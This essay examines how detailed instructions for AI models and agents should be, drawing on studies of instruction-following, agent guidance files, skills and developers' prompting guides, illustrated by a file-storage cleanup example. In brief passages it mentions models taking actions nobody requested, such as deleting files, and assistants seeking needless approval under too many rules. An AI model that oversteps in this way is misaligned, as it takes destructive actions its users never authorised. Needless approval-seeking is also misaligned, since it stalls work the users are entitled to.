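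Long lists are also more likely to contradict themselves. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that growing conflict between instructions is an important reason performance falls as more are added. Vasileva discarded impossible combinations before testing, which removed about 32 per cent of random sets of four rules and 98 per cent of sets of twelve. Four rules make 6 pairs and twelve make 66, so a 6 per cent chance that any given pair clashes would produce roughly these figures. Managers don't choose rules at random, but a manager who adds a rule after every mishap may never check it against all the old ones.

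It helps to attach each rule to the part of the work it concerns. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) had models draft documents with either up to 80 rules for particular sections or a much shorter list of rules for the whole document. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 out of 1 with the section rules and 0.71 with the general list, and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.88 and 0.65. The much weaker GPT-5 nano did better with the general list, probably because it could not handle so many section rules.

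### What models do without being told

A delegator can shorten the list by leaving out whatever the delegate would do anyway. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how much that is. The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. They wrote prompts that stated some requirements and omitted others, then checked the answers against all of them.

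In 41.1 per cent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. Models were good at guessing requirements about format (70.7 per cent) and poor at guessing those that applied only in certain circumstances (22.9 per cent), such as a warning about the weather. People seem to be bad at predicting which requirements models will guess. Without being told, models met 65.2 per cent of the requirements that came from developers' existing prompts, so much of what those developers had written was unnecessary.

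Stating every requirement didn't ensure that models met them all. Models met 98.7 per cent of requirements when a prompt stated only one, but with 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0 per cent and Llama 3.3 met 79.7 per cent. Omitting a requirement reduced compliance with it by 22.6 points on average, more than the drop of about 14 points that GPT-4o showed in the crowded prompt. If a requirement matters and the model might not guess it, stating it in a crowded prompt is therefore still likely to be better than leaving it out.

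Stating selected requirements worked better than stating all of them. Yang and colleagues had a program search for the best subset of the 19 requirements to give Llama 3.3. It dropped about half of them, which raised average compliance with the full set by 3.8 per cent and shortened the prompts by more than 40 per cent. These models are now old, and newer ones can probably guess more of the unstated requirements and follow longer lists. Both improvements reduce the harm from a badly chosen list, but only better guessing reduces the need to list requirements.

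### Steps, principles or just the goal

Most of the closest comparisons between detailed and general instructions involve files of standing guidance for AI agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on the same programming tasks with and without a file of instructions for working on the project. Files written by the project's developers raised success by 2.4 per cent, and files written by AI lowered it slightly, but all these differences could have been due to chance. The agents followed the files, which led them to explore and test more, and their costs rose by over 20 per cent on average.

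The measure of success was whether the code passed its tests. A file that makes an agent follow the company's conventions could be worth having even if it doesn't change that result, and Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to such requirements. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no improvement in correctness in three Python projects, though it couldn't rule out a gain of less than 10 to 15 points.

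Guidance about a particular kind of task is more useful. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested "skills", which are reusable instructions an agent can consult. Focused skills raised success by about 20 percentage points, while comprehensive ones raised it by 0.7. The harmful skills prescribed procedures that were correct in principle but too cumbersome or brittle for an agent to carry out routinely. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) compared versions of the same guidance on 30 tasks. Having guidance at all made the largest difference, and detailed checklists didn't reliably beat general principles.

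Task difficulty seems to matter too. *ORAgentBench* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the kind of planning and scheduling problems that companies solve with mathematics. Procedures written by experts raised its success rate on hard problems from 17.7 to 21.5 per cent, but lowered it by nearly three points on easy and medium ones. The changes are small, but they make sense, since an expert's procedure can help an agent that lacks a good method and distract one that already has one. Following the procedure could also make the agent more confident without making its answer more correct.

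A delegator who does want particular steps still has to decide how to present them. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of having a model follow a procedure. In one, the model received the whole procedure at the start. In the other, a separate program kept track of progress and told the model what to do at each turn. With the whole procedure, the model failed in 11.5 per cent of conversations for travel booking, 0.5 per cent for technical support and 5 per cent for insurance claims. When the program directed it, the rates were 24, 9 and 17 per cent. An AI model graded the conversations, so the exact rates are uncertain, but failures were less frequent with the whole procedure in all three tasks.

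*How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) tested agents on 85 web tasks using the same recorded steps in different layouts, and found that grouping the steps under subgoals worked better than a flat list. Both experiments suggest that delegates follow steps better when they know what the steps are meant to achieve.

### Developers' advice on prescriptive prompts

The makers of the leading models now advise users to prescribe less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the outcome, the criteria for success and the constraints, and listing steps only when every step is required. It also recommends keeping words such as "always" and "never" for rules with no exceptions. OpenAI advises ordinary ChatGPT users to describe a process only when the process itself matters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*.

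OpenAI reports that in a sample of internal tests with GPT-5.6, shorter standing instructions raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 per cent and cut total tokens by 41 to 66 per cent. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can make results worse.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80 per cent of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. One deleted rule was to write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line. This prevented many bad comments by older models, but it was wrong for complex code that needed a longer explanation and for users with other preferences. The new instruction is to match the surrounding code.

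Neither company has published these tests in enough detail for outsiders to check them, and both have an interest in presenting their models as needing little supervision. Anthropic says it first gave Claude Code strong rules to avoid worst cases such as deleting files. Ordinary coding tests are unlikely to detect a disaster that happens once in 10,000 sessions, so an unchanged score is good evidence that the rules about comments were unnecessary, but not that Claude Code can do without rules against rare disasters.

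The guides recommend prescribing less of the method while keeping such rules. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.6 still tells users to require confirmation for destructive actions and purchases. Anthropic's guide for Fable 5 tells them to state what the model should not do, because the model occasionally takes actions nobody requested.

### The case for detail

Detail is most valuable where an error cannot be undone. The finished storage instruction therefore specified the order of copying, checking and deleting, because an assistant that took those steps in another order could lose a file.

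Models can't always be relied on to supply such sequences themselves. *Beyond Trajectory Similarity* (2026) tested models that plan surgery from video. Without an explicit procedure, their plans often sounded plausible but omitted critical steps or mixed in steps from another phase of the operation. But compulsory stages remove options, and *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) argues that they are worthwhile only if they prevent enough serious mistakes to make up for this. A compulsory check before deletion easily meets that standard, but a compulsory order for compressing files probably doesn't.

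Stated requirements also make a delegate more predictable. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, compliance with a requirement varied more than twice as much between prompts when they didn't state it. The evidence is strongest for constraints. Agents in Huang and colleagues' tests nearly always kept to constraints that the instruction stated in full, and usually broke them otherwise.

A third advantage is that the work stays the same when the model changes. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. When a prompt didn't state a requirement, compliance fell by more than 20 per cent in 5.9 per cent of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. One update to GPT-4o made its answers 48 per cent less likely to be easy to skim. An assistant that has always kept file names unchanged without being told to could therefore start changing them after an unannounced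 update.

Separating requirements from methods reconciles this with the developers' warnings that old, detailed prompts work badly with new models. Yang and colleagues mostly tested requirements, the properties of the result that the user wants whichever model does the work. The developers mainly warn about prescribed methods, which often make up for a particular model's weaknesses. "Keep file names unchanged" will still be useful after an update, but "list the files twice, because you sometimes miss some" may not be.

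Detail also makes work easier to audit. If the procedure requires Dana to open a sample of the copies before anyone deletes the originals, an auditor can look for a record of that check. With an open plan, the auditor first has to work out what the assistant was trying to do. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) argues that explicit procedures can show which prerequisite a failed plan didn't meet, but only if the agent judges reliably whether it has met each one. An assistant's note that "the copy opens correctly" is much less useful than Dana opening the copy, and the paper recommends also checking the system's actual state when the stakes are high.

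### Signs that an instruction is too closed

Repeated exceptions are the easiest sign that an instruction fixes too much. If the assistant has asked four times this month to depart from the same rule, and the manager agreed each time after looking at the facts, the rule is probably wrong. The manager should replace it with the principle behind those four decisions. But frequent exceptions don't always mean the rule is wrong. The hiring managers who most often overruled a useful test chose workers who left sooner, so it is worth checking how the exceptions turned out before changing the rule.

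A more serious sign is that the assistant follows the instruction correctly but the result is useless. The assistant deletes the three folders and reports success, but the bill stays the same because the company had already paid for the space. A manager who checks only whether the steps were completed can easily miss such a failure, but will find it by comparing the result with the original purpose, in this case by reading the next invoice. More detailed steps won't help if the manager chose the wrong folders, but telling the assistant about the bill might.

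The delegate's questions can give an earlier warning. If the assistant asks, "Step 4 is to delete the March folder. Shall I delete the March folder?", it is only restating the step. It may be asking because too many rules tell it to seek approval, or because it doesn't know enough about the purpose to ask anything better. If it knew that the manager wanted a lower bill, it could say, "Deleting the March folder won't reduce the bill, because we've already paid for the space. Do you still want me to delete it?"
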